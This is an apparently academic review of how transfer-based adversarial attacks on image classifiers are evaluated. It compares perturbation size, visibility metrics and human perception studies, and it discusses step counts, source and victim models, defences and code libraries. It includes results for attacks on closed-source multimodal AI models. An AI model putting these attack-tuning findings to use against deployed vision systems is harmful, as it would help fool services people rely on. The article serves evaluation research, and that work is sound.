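In the three-image example with E = 10, the transfer attack's distances of 2, 5 and 8 score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 50%. The query-based attack averages 17% and the direct attack 96%. If the third image needed 88 instead of 8, the transfer attack's average would fall only to 43%, whereas the score of Maho and colleagues would fall sharply. The average also needs no reference attacks. A researcher can compute it without feedback by running a fixed-limit attack afresh at each limit, submitting each image once and averaging the success rates.

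The measure does need a maximum perturbation size, E. With E = 6, the transfer attack in the example scores 28% instead of 50%. Bouniot and colleagues use two values of E for CIFAR-10, 16 and 30. They consider a perturbation above 16 visible, and one above 30 large enough that a person no longer recognises the class. These judgements apply to images of 32 by 32 pixels and may not hold for larger photographs.

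An average can also hide where two attacks differ. Over the seven clip ranges from 10 to 70 in Petrov and Hospedales' comparison, I-FGSM averages 78.7% and FGSM 74.3%, but I-FGSM's 4.4-point lead comes entirely from the middle of the range.

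## Whether equal size means equally visible

Researchers limit the size of a perturbation so that people won't notice it, but size is only a stand-in for visibility. Petrov and Hospedales point out that a perturbation that adds a single speck can have the same L∞ norm as one that ruins the picture. Scores that reward small perturbations have the same weakness if two perturbations of equal size can look very different.

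### What the visibility measures compute

Several measures are meant to reflect more closely what people see. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use five of these measures in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, the retitled latest version of their comparison of 23 attacks.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is just RMSE on another scale:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\mathrm{RMSE}}$$

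A higher value means a smaller change, and halving the RMSE adds about 6 decibels. Like RMSE, the value can be the same for a faint change to the whole image and for one glaring dot.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of the two images at the same position:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu'+c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu^2+\mu'^2+c_1)(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the two patches, σ² and σ′² their variances, and σₓₓ′ their covariance. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are small. Identical images score 1. Unlike PSNR, SSIM takes the picture's content into account. Suppose an attack adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. In a patch of sky whose own standard deviation is 5, the factor without the brightness terms drops to about 0.52. In a patch of foliage with a standard deviation of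 50, it drops only to 0.98, because the texture hides the noise.

Petrov and Hospedales preferred SSIM to the L∞ norm because earlier research had found that SSIM agrees better with human perception than the average pixel change does. They considered SSIM a poor measure for attacks that rotate or scale the image. A slightly rotated photograph looks normal, but its patches no longer line up with those of the original.

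ΔE measures colour difference. Zhao and colleagues use the CIEDE2000 version, which compares the lightness, strength and hue of each pixel's colour before and after the attack, weighted to approximate human judgement. They average it over all pixels, so the result does not reflect how the changes are arranged. On a plain background, the same colour changes would give the same average ΔE whether they were scattered at random or formed a conspicuous pattern.

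The other two measures use neural networks. LPIPS passes both images through a network, here AlexNet, and compares the internal features at each position:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} d_{\cos}\left(f^l_{hw}(x),\, f^l_{hw}(x')\right)$$

The features f come from layer l, which has H by W positions, and d is the cosine distance between them. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two whole sets of images. It takes the features that Inception v3 computes for each image, fits a Gaussian distribution to each set and measures how far apart the distributions are:

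$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu-\mu'\|_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2\sqrt{\Sigma\Sigma'}\right)$$

This time μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features. FID never compares an altered image with its own original, so replacing every photograph with another from the same set, using each once, would give an FID of zero.

LPIPS and FID both use features from image classifiers, which adversarial examples are meant to disrupt. Both scores can therefore rise because an attack works, even if a person sees little difference. The risk is greatest for FID, because it uses Inception v3, which is also one of the victim models in the study.

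Petrov and Hospedales tried and rejected a related measure, the Inception Score, which rates a set of images without comparing them to the originals. As they widened the clip range, the images got steadily worse, but the score followed no pattern.

### Visibility at a limit of 16

Zhao and colleagues ran the 23 transfer attacks and a PGD baseline on 5,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the source model and a perturbation limit of 16/255 for every attack. The next table shows some of their results. The success rate is the average over the four undefended victims (DenseNet-121, VGG-19, Inception v3 and a vision transformer), and the RMSE is calculated from the PSNR.

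| Attack | Success rate | PSNR | RMSE | SSIM | ΔE | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.3% | 28.1 | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 | 34 |
| DI | 76.2% | 28.0 | 10.2 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 | 66 |
| MI-FGSM | 62.8% | 24.9 | 14.6 | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.290 | 48 |
| TAP | 58.2% | 25.7 | 13.2 | 0.560 | 0.743 | 0.314 | 85 |
| FIA | 86.2% | 26.5 | 12.0 | 0.647 | 0.755 | 0.225 | 140 |
| RFA (L2) | 87.0% | 27.1 | 11.2 | 0.720 | 0.701 | 0.185 | 70 |
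| RFA (L∞) | 75.2% | 24.5 | 15.1 | 0.751 | 0.906 | 0.226 | 60 |
| GAPF | 92.7% | 25.4 | 13.7 | 0.641 | 0.846 | 0.250 | 215 |
| CDA | 94.6% | 24.2 | 15.7 | 0.605 | 1.022 | 0.337 | 1,099 |

TAP and FIA disrupt the source model's internal features. RFA uses a source model adversarially trained against L2 perturbations in one version and L∞ perturbations in the other. GAPF and CDA are generation-based attacks.

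Every transfer attack is more visible than PGD on all five measures, except that both versions of RFA have a better SSIM than PGD. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current attacks sacrifice invisibility for transfer, and that the attacks that transfer best tend to be the most visible.

The difference in visibility from PGD is sometimes tiny, though. DI's PSNR, SSIM, ΔE and LPIPS are all within 1% of PGD's, but its success rate is 22 points higher. MI-FGSM is far more visible than DI and transfers less well.

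The link between visibility and transfer also depends heavily on how visibility is measured. Zhao and colleagues don't give a correlation, but one can be calculated from their tables. Over all 25 rows (RFA has two), the rank correlation between success rate and visibility is 0.72 for FID, 0.35 for ΔE, 0.32 for PSNR, 0.16 for LPIPS and 0.04 for SSIM. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. With 25 rows, anything below about 0.4 could easily be chance, so the link is clear only for FID.

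FID is also the measure most likely to rise just because an attack succeeds. When the limit is lowered from 16 to 8, CDA's FID falls by a factor of more than 14, from 1,099 to 76, while PGD's falls by only about half. CDA's PSNR improves by the usual 6 decibels or so, but its success rate against Inception v3 drops from 97.8% to 34.4%. The huge FID at 16 probably reflects how thoroughly CDA fooled the network, since nearly all its images ended up in one class.

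### Success rates at equal visibility

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment at a limit of 8, which gives two points on each attack's curve of success rate against perturbation size. A straight line between them gives a rough estimate of how well each attack would transfer at an RMSE of 10, the size of PGD's perturbation at a limit of 16.

| Attack | Limit 8: success (RMSE) | Limit 16: success (RMSE) | Estimate at RMSE 10 |
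|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 36.3% (5.3) | 54.3% (10.0) | 54% |
| MI-FGSM | 46.0% (6.3) | 62.8% (14.6) | 53% |
| CDA | 41.3% (7.7) | 94.6% (15.7) | 57% |
| DI | 62.8% (5.4) | 76.2% (10.2) | 76% |
| GAPF | 65.6% (7.4) | 92.7% (13.7) | 77% |
| RFA (L2) | 73.6% (6.4) | 87.0% (11.2) | 84% |

MI-FGSM's lead over PGD disappears, and CDA falls from first place to just above PGD. DI, GAPF and RFA keep a lead of more than 20 points. Matching the attacks by LPIPS instead, at PGD's value of 0.175, changes each estimate by at most three points.

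The true curves aren't straight, and CDA's rises so steeply that its estimate could be far off. The attacks also had unequal resources, since MI-FGSM took ten steps while DI took 50 and used five copies of the image at each. Even so, the estimates suggest that MI-FGSM owes its lead over PGD mainly to a larger and more visible perturbation, whereas DI perturbs the image in a better direction. At a limit of 8, DI transfers as well as MI-FGSM does at 16, with less than a quarter of the LPIPS.

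### Ten students and a classifier

In the latest version of the study, ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples also compared pairs of altered images and chose the one with better visual quality, or called them similar. The 3,000 pairs covered every possible pairing of attacks on each of ten original photographs. The students rated the generation-based attacks worst, in line with most of the measures.

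The test is small, since it compared any two attacks on only ten photographs. It also ranks altered images against one another, so it doesn't show whether someone who saw just one of them would notice anything wrong. That would matter more to an attacker, because a person checking uploaded images normally doesn't have the original for comparison.

A perturbation that no person can see may still reveal to software which attack was used. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to identify the attack that had produced an image, and it was right 60% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. It recognised the generation-based attacks perfectly.

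### SCOOTER

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test on people. It studied unrestricted attacks, which can change pixels by any amount but are designed to keep the image natural, for instance by giving a wall another plausible colour.

They recruited participants online and screened them for colour blindness, understanding of the task and attention. Of these, 346 gave usable answers, with 50 to 74 people for each of six attacks. Each participant saw 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, usually without the matching originals, and rated each photograph from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

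To pass, an attack's images had to have an average rating within 0.2 of the real images' average. Fazlija and colleagues based this margin on how much the average for real images varied in simulations with smaller groups. They used an equivalence test, which assumes that the difference is larger than 0.2, so an attack passed only if the ratings provided enough evidence against that assumption. With an ordinary significance test, which assumes no difference, an attack could have passed just because the study was too small to detect one.

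| Attack | How it alters the image | Success on the attacked model | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
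| NCF | Recolours regions | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

All six failed by a wide margin. Even AdvPP, which uses a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise), had a gap more than five times the permitted difference. AdvPP also made people doubt the real photographs, whose average rating fell to 0.59. Participants took about 23 minutes instead of the usual 18 or 19.

The attacked model partly explains these poor results. Fazlija and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which probably forces attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary network would. The participants also knew that some images were altered and looked for signs of it, which a casual viewer wouldn't do.

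Fazlija and colleagues write that success against the model is not associated with invisibility. In their table, the least successful attack has the smallest gap and the most successful has the largest, and the rank correlation between success and gap is 0.71. Six attacks are too few to establish the trade-off this suggests.

They tested transfer on four ordinary networks and found almost no correlation between how realistic an image looked to people and how widely it transferred. They also examined the transfer attack by Liu and colleagues, which adjusts the perturbation size for each image, but it isn't among the six attacks in the main results.

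### How well the measures predict human ratings

SCOOTER's ratings also provide a check on the automatic measures. The Fréchet distance, which uses FID's formula with features from a newer network called DINOv2, was best for NCF (147) and worst for AdvPP (1,865), but people ranked these two attacks in the opposite order.

This comparison is probably flawed as evidence against FID. It counted only successful images, so NCF had about 2,700 images and AdvPP about 240. Estimates of the Fréchet distance tend to be too high for small samples. Apart from cAdv, the distances of the six attacks fall steadily as the number of images rises, so the ranking may largely reflect sample size.

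Measures that compare each altered image with its original don't have this problem, but they did poorly too. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them. The best, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the human ratings, and for three of the attacks it was close to zero. They also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to rate the images. It flagged most of the altered images from four attacks, but only 29% of those from AdvPP.

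These results come from recolouring and diffusion models, so they may not hold for perturbations within a limit of 16. It would still be risky to assume that people would notice a small difference in SSIM or LPIPS.

### Real cost or measurement error

The results of Zhao and colleagues have two possible interpretations. Attacks may transfer better partly because their changes are more noticeable to people. Or the measures may overstate how visible smooth changes are, and people would accept such changes more readily than fine noise.

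The L∞ version of RFA is the strongest evidence that measures of visibility can disagree. It is the second most visible attack by PSNR but the least visible by SSIM. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to smooth perturbations that leave the image's structure mostly intact. The two rankings can't both reflect how visible the attack is, and an evaluation that used only PSNR might treat RFA unfairly.

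Human ratings suggest that generation-based attacks make more noticeable changes. The students rated these attacks worst, even though their perturbations are also fairly smooth. Perturbation size alone doesn't seem to explain this, because GAPF's RMSE is smaller than MI-FGSM's. If anything, PSNR may understate how visible GAPF's changes are. SCOOTER's participants easily spotted recoloured images, so that study doesn't support the idea that people readily accept natural-looking changes either.

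It seems most likely that some attacks do transfer better at the expense of being more visible, while others only appear more visible because the measures are faulty. Human ratings of the same attacks at several sizes would help show which explanation applies to each attack. For each one, researchers could find the largest perturbation that still passes an equivalence test like SCOOTER's, and then compare success rates at those sizes. If CDA's lead vanished, it would have come from using more visible perturbations. If CDA could use a much larger RMSE than DI before people noticed, PSNR would have overstated how visible CDA's perturbations are compared with DI's.

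An experiment that takes less work could show how far LPIPS and FID respond to the attack's success. Flipping each finished perturbation upside down before adding it to the image would preserve its size and much of its texture, but should remove most of its effect on the classifier. If LPIPS and FID then fell sharply while people saw no improvement, the original scores would have reflected a network's failure rather than visible changes to the image. This wouldn't work for an attack whose perturbations still fool the classifier when flipped.

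Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of testing one attack at about £215. At that rate, the full experiment, with 24 attacks at five sizes each, would cost around £26,000.

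## Other settings that change the ranking

A comparison between two attacks can be unfair even if they change the image equally in size and visibility. One attack may compute 15 gradients for every one the other computes, or use a source model that happens to suit it. Many of these settings also affect the total change to the image, even under a fixed per-pixel limit of 16, so the attacks may again differ in size if the settings are unequal.

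### Copies of the image

An input-transformation attack can transform the image once per step, or transform several copies and average their gradients. Averaging gives a steadier update direction, but computation grows in proportion to the number of copies.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the studies introducing SI, VT and Admix gave each new attack several copies per step but the older DI and TI only one. (TI shifts the image, SI rescales its pixel values, VT adds random noise, and Admix blends in part of an image from another class.) When all five attacks used five copies, DI came first, TI second, and Admix, the newest, last. More copies improved every attack, and DI and TI stayed ahead throughout.

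Zhao and colleagues explain the order by the diversity of the transformed images, which they measured by how much each transformation changed the logit of the model's top class. DI changed it most, by 0.23, followed by Admix at −0.035 and TI at 0.0017. SI and VT each changed it by less than 0.0005. Diversity explains DI's lead better than Admix's failure. If we ignore the sign, Admix changes the logit about 20 times as much as TI, so its images should be the second most diverse of the five.

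Attacks that sample gradients around the current image also benefit from extra computation. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tried different numbers of samples per step for GRA, PGN and VMI-FGSM (VT combined with momentum). Success rates rose a lot up to about 15 samples, and those of GRA and PGN kept rising beyond that.

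At their usual settings, attacks compute very different numbers of gradients. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) lists values that match the original papers: 20 samples per step for PGN, 20 transformed images for SIA and BSR, and five scaled copies of each of three mixed images for Admix. Over ten steps, MI-FGSM computes 10 gradients, at one per step, while Admix computes 150 and SIA computes 200.

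Extra copies could also enlarge the perturbation, because steadier gradients make successive steps more likely to have the same sign. The effect seems small for DI, which had an RMSE of 10.2 with five copies in Zhao and colleagues' visibility tests, compared with 10.0 for PGD.

### The number of steps

Zhao and colleagues ran the momentum attack MI-FGSM and two variants, NI and PI, for many more steps than usual. All three converged within about ten steps, and running them longer often reduced their success rates. Earlier studies had missed this because they tried only a few step counts, typically around ten. Before computing each gradient, NI and PI shift the input along past gradients. NI uses all of them and PI only the latest, and transfer got worse as attacks used more past gradients. In targeted attacks, PI didn't peak early, and its success rate eventually reached 9.4%.

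Because of these results, Zhao and colleagues gave momentum attacks 10 steps in their main comparison and other iterative attacks 50. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses 10 steps for momentum attacks and 200 for the others, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, to avoid underestimating attacks by stopping them too soon. But in one comparison with two source models, it runs every method for 80 steps. Setting the number of steps by type of attack shows how well each attack can do at its best. Using the same number for all comes closer to comparing them at equal computation, but may disadvantage momentum attacks.

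Running a plain iterative attack for too many steps can also reduce transfer. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026), PGD transferred less well when it ran for 40 steps.

Other attacks need hundreds of steps, as two 2026 studies of targeted attacks on commercial multimodal models (AI systems that accept images as well as text) found. The attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) had these average success rates on three such models:

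| Steps, at a limit of 16 | Success | Limit, at 300 steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29.0% | 4 | 4.0% |
| 100 | 48.7% | 8 | 28.3% |
| 300 | 60.0% | 16 | 60.0% |
| 500 | 62.3% | 32 | 80.0% |

Cutting the steps from 300 to 50 weakens the attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) about as much as halving its perturbation limit. A study that ran it for 50 steps as a baseline would make it look half as good as it is. Its average success rate over six models rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300. The rate was 82.5% at 400 steps and 84.5% at 500, which looks more like a plateau than a steady decline.

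Adding steps tends to enlarge the perturbation if step length stays constant, but it can shrink the perturbation if the attacker shortens the steps so that their lengths still add up to 16. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, MI-FGSM's RMSE was already 14.6 after ten steps, close to the maximum of 16. If transfer later falls with steps of constant length, the cause is therefore probably a worse direction rather than a smaller perturbation.

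### "New plus old" against "old"

Many attacks combine easily, since one may change the image before the gradient computation and another may change how the gradient is used afterwards. Researchers often add a new attack to an old one and compare the combination with the old attack alone. According to Zhao and colleagues, half of the existing studies did this. For example, the study that introduced TI tested it in combination with DI but did not compare the two directly.

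Zhao and colleagues object that such a test shows only what the new attack adds to the old one. The combination has an extra component and often uses more computation, so some improvement is expected. The test doesn't show which attack is better, which an attacker choosing between two similar methods needs to know. They therefore reduced every attack to its core idea in their own comparison.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues contains comparisons of the kind they object to. It runs most input-transformation attacks on top of MI-FGSM, which uses momentum. On the 12 models other than the source, the average success rate is 45.6% for DI and 33.1% for MI-FGSM. The 12.5-point gap therefore measures what random resizing adds to momentum, rather than how DI alone compares with momentum. It is easier to compare two input-transformation attacks when both use momentum.

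Combining attacks can also change the perturbation's size. Momentum usually makes it much larger, so if only the new attack includes momentum, part of its lead may come from the larger perturbation.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues set out to test over a hundred attacks under common conditions, usually with ResNet-50 as the source, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten steps for untargeted attacks. The next table gives the best and worst untargeted attack of each type, with averages calculated from the published success rates for the 12 other models. For ensemble attacks, the averages exclude all four source models.

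| Type of attack | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | MEF, 76% | I-FGSM, 22% |
| Input transformation | OPS, 90% | TI, 34% |
| Advanced objective | BFA, 69% | ATA, 22% |
| Model-related, built on ResNet-50 | DRA, 86% | ANA, 33% |
| Generation-based | LTP, 73% | FAP, 39% |
| Ensemble | MBA, 63% | Ghost, 30% |

The leading attacks use different methods. MEF looks for regions where the source model's loss stays high all around the image. DRA retrains the source model so that its gradients better reflect how images of each class are distributed. MBA fine-tunes the source model once and then samples many slightly different versions of it. DRA, LTP and MBA all need training before the attack starts, and a ten-step limit doesn't include that training.

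Many newer attacks don't beat older ones. The benchmark lists 21 gradient-based attacks after VMI-FGSM, and ten of them score lower than VMI-FGSM's 49%. Wang and colleagues name AI-FGTM (31%) and AdaMSI-FGM (35%) and take their low scores as a sign that the original studies made unfair comparisons.

The benchmark's comparison of VMI-FGSM and AI-FGTM isn't entirely fair either. At every step, VMI-FGSM averages gradients from the neighbourhood of the image, whereas AI-FGTM computes a single gradient. The difference between their results might be smaller if both attacks used the same total number of gradients.

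Among the input-transformation attacks, the older baseline is DEM, which averages over several copies of the image resized by different factors and scores 65%. Six later attacks score lower, and three of them, ATTA, LPM and MaskBlock, score between 35% and 37%, below even ordinary DI. ANA, from the model-related group, scores almost the same as MI-FGSM, the attack it builds on.

In the ensemble comparison, the plain ensemble baseline scores 52.2% on the nine models it wasn't built on, and only MBA clearly beats it. AdaEA scores 52.6%, SMER 51.7%, SVRE 51.4% and CWA 43.2%. Wang and colleagues' own table therefore doesn't support their conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal and that these four methods outperform a plain ensemble. Even in the published averages over all 13 models, three of the four score below the baseline.

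### The disagreement about DI

The five attacks that Zhao and colleagues compared rank in almost the opposite order in the benchmark. Admix averages 53.0%, VMI-FGSM 48.8%, DI 45.6%, SI 43.5% and TI 33.9%. Zhao and colleagues ranked DI and TI first and Admix last.

Several settings differ:

- Zhao and colleagues gave each attack five copies per step. Wang and colleagues leave such settings to their code. If they followed the original papers, Admix averaged 15 gradients per step and DI used one.
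- The usual version of Admix includes SI's scaled copies. Zhao and colleagues kept only the core idea of each attack, so their Admix was probably a weaker one.
- Wang and colleagues combine the attacks with momentum, and Zhao and colleagues don't.
- In the main comparisons, these attacks took 50 steps in one study and 10 in the other.

In the 2026 benchmark, Admix beats DI on each of the three convolutional victims and four vision transformers, so the choice of victims doesn't seem to be the reason.

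The number of copies is the most likely explanation. DEM, which works much like DI with several copies, supports this by beating Admix by 12 points in the same benchmark. However, DEM also varies the resizing factor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of copies. The two studies also differ in perturbation size because of momentum. DI had an RMSE of about 10 without momentum, and the RMSE is probably well above that with it.

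Even if Zhao and colleagues are right about those five attacks, their result doesn't show that DI is the best input-transformation attack today, because all five date from 2021 or earlier. OPS, L2T, DeCoWA and BSR all beat even DEM, although some of BSR's lead may come from the 20 copies it normally uses.

### The choice of victims

Most early transfer studies used only convolutional networks as victims. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) retested 12 attack methods on 18 models of four types. These were convolutional networks, vision transformers, spiking networks (whose units pass on discrete pulses) and dynamic networks (which process a small version of the image first and process details only if their confidence is low). The tests used 5,000 images that all the source models classified correctly, and counted only the adversarial versions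 that fooled the source. The table gives some of the success rates, in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the source.

| Victim | PGD | TI | DI | MI-FGSM | SGM | LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.9 | 31.2 | 76.3 | 62.0 | 85.4 | 91.5 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 2.3 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Spiking ResNet-34 | 53.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 | 76.0 | 63.9 | 79.3 |
| Dynamic ResNet-50, 96-pixel patches | 7.7 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 18.0 | 19.2 | 17.5 |

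TI is the worst of these attacks on VGG-16 but the best on the dynamic network. The best attack on VGG-16 is LinBP, which skips some of the source model's nonlinear layers when computing the gradient. SGM, which gives more weight to gradients from skip connections, is the best on the transformer. Yu and colleagues conclude that the field had overestimated transferability, and that no adversarial example transferred to all popular models.

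The choice of source model also affects the success rates and the gap between attacks. DI had a success rate of 8.8% and MI-FGSM 5.5% when transferring from ResNet-50 to a Swin transformer. With a vision transformer as the source, the rates rose to 53.4% for DI and 18.7% for MI-FGSM.

Some rankings change even when the source and victim architectures stay the same. For transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, Yu and colleagues measured success rates of 62.0% for MI-FGSM and 56.9% for VMI-FGSM, while Wang and colleagues measured 57.9% and 70.8%. Differences in the number of steps or sampled gradients could explain the reversal, since both are known to affect these attacks.

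A defence can work better against some kinds of perturbation than others. Zhao and colleagues found that CDA's success rate ranged from 3.9% to 100% across nine defences. NRP, a network trained to remove smooth perturbations, cleaned CDA's images well, but DiffPure, which is better suited to removing fine noise, did not. The 2026 benchmark found the reverse, with CDA (there called CDTP) scoring 70.8% against NRP and 32.5% against DiffPure. A defence's settings may therefore matter as much as which defences a study includes.

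The choice of victim model can change how much perturbation size matters, though it doesn't change the size itself, because the attacker finishes the image before any victim receives it. Yu and colleagues found that the attacks that transferred best at one perturbation limit weren't always the best at another.

All of these victims are public models. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on commercial cloud services on a large scale, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it covered only attacks from before 2017, such as FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's. Its results therefore can't show whether DI, momentum or any later method keeps its rank on a commercial service. Those three older attacks can also differ greatly in perturbation size.

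### Defended source models

Benchmarks normally include defended victims, but they rarely let the attacker use a defended source. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (November 2025) did both, with nine attacks and 181 models. The perturbation limits were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The paper measured how many percentage points each attack took off the victims' clean accuracy, so mistakes the victims make without an attack don't inflate the results.

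These are the average losses of 66 defended CIFAR-10 models. The defended source is the one with median robustness.

| Attack | Undefended source | Defended source |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Admix | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| PGN | 3.7 | 16.0 |
| VNI-FGSM | 3.4 | 17.2 |
| AutoAttack | 1.6 | 12.8 |

VNI-FGSM is a relative of VMI-FGSM, and AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks for testing robustness. The first four attacks rank in the opposite order when the source changes. The undefended source isn't always the same model, though, because the researchers used the sources from each attack's original paper where they could.

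The study summarises the effect by treating the test as a game in which the attacker chooses an attack and a source, the defender chooses whether to defend the model, and both play their best strategy. On CIFAR-10, allowing defended sources raised the expected loss of accuracy from 4.61 to 17.19 points, a factor of 3.73. On ImageNet, the loss rose by 4.22 points, a factor of 2.15.

But defended sources aren't better in general. Undefended CIFAR-10 victims lost 71 points on average to attacks from undefended sources, but only 21 to attacks from the median defended source. An attacker does best by matching the source to the victim, defended or undefended. LGV was an exception, since undefended victims lost 86 points to it even with the defended source. The researchers think this is because LGV keeps training the source at a high learning rate, which may undo the defence.

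A defended source can also make perturbations larger. In Zhao and colleagues' visibility tests, RFA with a source trained against L∞ perturbations had an RMSE of 15.1, compared with 10.0 for PGD. Some of the 3.73-fold increase may therefore come from larger perturbations rather than better directions.

### Random resizing and robust sources

DI's random resizing, a common default in transfer attacks, can raise or lower the success rate, depending on the source model. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) added DI to MI-FGSM and tested it on four ordinary ImageNet networks, with a perturbation limit of 16 and ten steps of 2. DI raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the source was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the source was an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

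They then kept the architecture and training method fixed and varied only the perturbation limit used in the source model's adversarial training. The victim was a Swin transformer.

| Training limit (in 255ths) | Without DI | With DI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
| 0.5 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
| 1 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
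| 4 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

Even slight robustness made DI harmful against Swin, but against a second victim the harm became clear only at training limits of 2 or more. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10 and close to zero on CIFAR-100.

A possible explanation, suggested by Jiang and Chen, is that an ordinary model's gradient changes erratically when the image changes slightly, and averaging over random versions of the image smooths out these changes. A robust model's gradient is already steady, so resizing mostly shifts it in the wrong direction. Measurements on 15 models support this. Averaging made the gradient less variable on all six ordinary models and more variable on eight of the nine robust ones. But the ninth robust model, trained with a limit of 8, lost 6.6 points with DI, when the explanation implies it should have benefited.

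They also measured DI's two components separately. On robust sources, resizing subtracted 9.7 points and shifting the image subtracted 2.3. On ordinary sources, resizing added 4.4 points and shifting added 8.5.

Testing new attacks in combination with an older one can change their ranking. Jiang and Chen added DI to ten attacks and tried them on Swin. With the robust source, all ten transferred less well, although several differences were too small to mean much. SIA fell from first place to fifth. SSA, which alters the image's frequencies, dropped from 41.8% to 26.2% and from sixth place to last.

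Random resizing may also make the perturbation smaller. With a robust source, successive steps would normally be very similar. Resizing makes them less similar, so more of their changes cancel. The smaller perturbation might explain part of the lost transfer, which could be tested by comparing the RMSE with and without DI.

These results seem to conflict with *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, where defended sources did much worse than undefended ones on undefended ImageNet victims. The perturbation limits probably explain much of the difference. Jiang and Chen's attacks had a limit of 16, while the other study used 4, which many defended models are trained to withstand. The strength of the defence matters too. In the table above, the source trained with a limit of 8 barely beats the ordinary one.

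### Software defaults

Experiments with the same attack, source, victim and perturbation limit can still give very different results. Jiang and Chen used two code libraries, torchattacks and TransferAttack (by Wang and colleagues). MI-FGSM scored 68.6% with torchattacks and 42.2% with TransferAttack when transferred from the robust ResNet-50 to Swin. From the ordinary ResNet-50, it scored 40.9% and 23.9%, respectively. Adding DI to the attack from the ordinary ResNet-50 raised the score by 13.2 points with torchattacks and 0.2 points with TransferAttack.

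Jiang and Chen say that the libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preprocessing, and they warn against comparing absolute success rates between them. The number and size of the steps also affect how much steps in opposite directions cancel out, so the perturbations may well have differed in size even though the limit was the same.

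## Why no single score has been agreed

Even if researchers all used the same source models, victim models, step counts and software, they would still have to reduce each attack's curve of success rate against perturbation size to one number. Every way of doing so involves a choice that can't be made from the data alone.

### Curves that cross

Suppose attack A fools a victim model on 40% of images at a perturbation limit of 4 and on 60% at a limit of 16, while attack B fools it on 20% and 90%.

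| Attack | Limit 4 | Limit 16 | Equal weights | Three-to-one weight on limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 55% | 37.5% |

B wins with equal weights, but A wins once the smaller limit gets more than 60% of the weight. The usual success rate at 16 gives all the weight to the larger limit, without making that choice explicit. The reward of 1/ε that Liu and colleagues used counts a success at 4 four times as much as one at 16, which would put A ahead by 44% to 34%.

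One could try to derive the weights from the risk of discovery. Say that a person who checks uploads rejects half of all images altered at a limit of 16 and none at 4. A's best result is then at 4, where 40% of its images get through and fool the model. B's best is at 16, with 45%, so B is the better choice. If the checker instead rejects 60% of the images altered at 16, B drops to 36% and A is better. The ranking therefore depends on how many altered images the checker rejects, which will vary from one service to another.

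Crossings do occur in practice. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares seven attacks at both limits, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source and three other ordinary networks as victims:

| Attack | Limit 16 | Limit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% |
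| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% |

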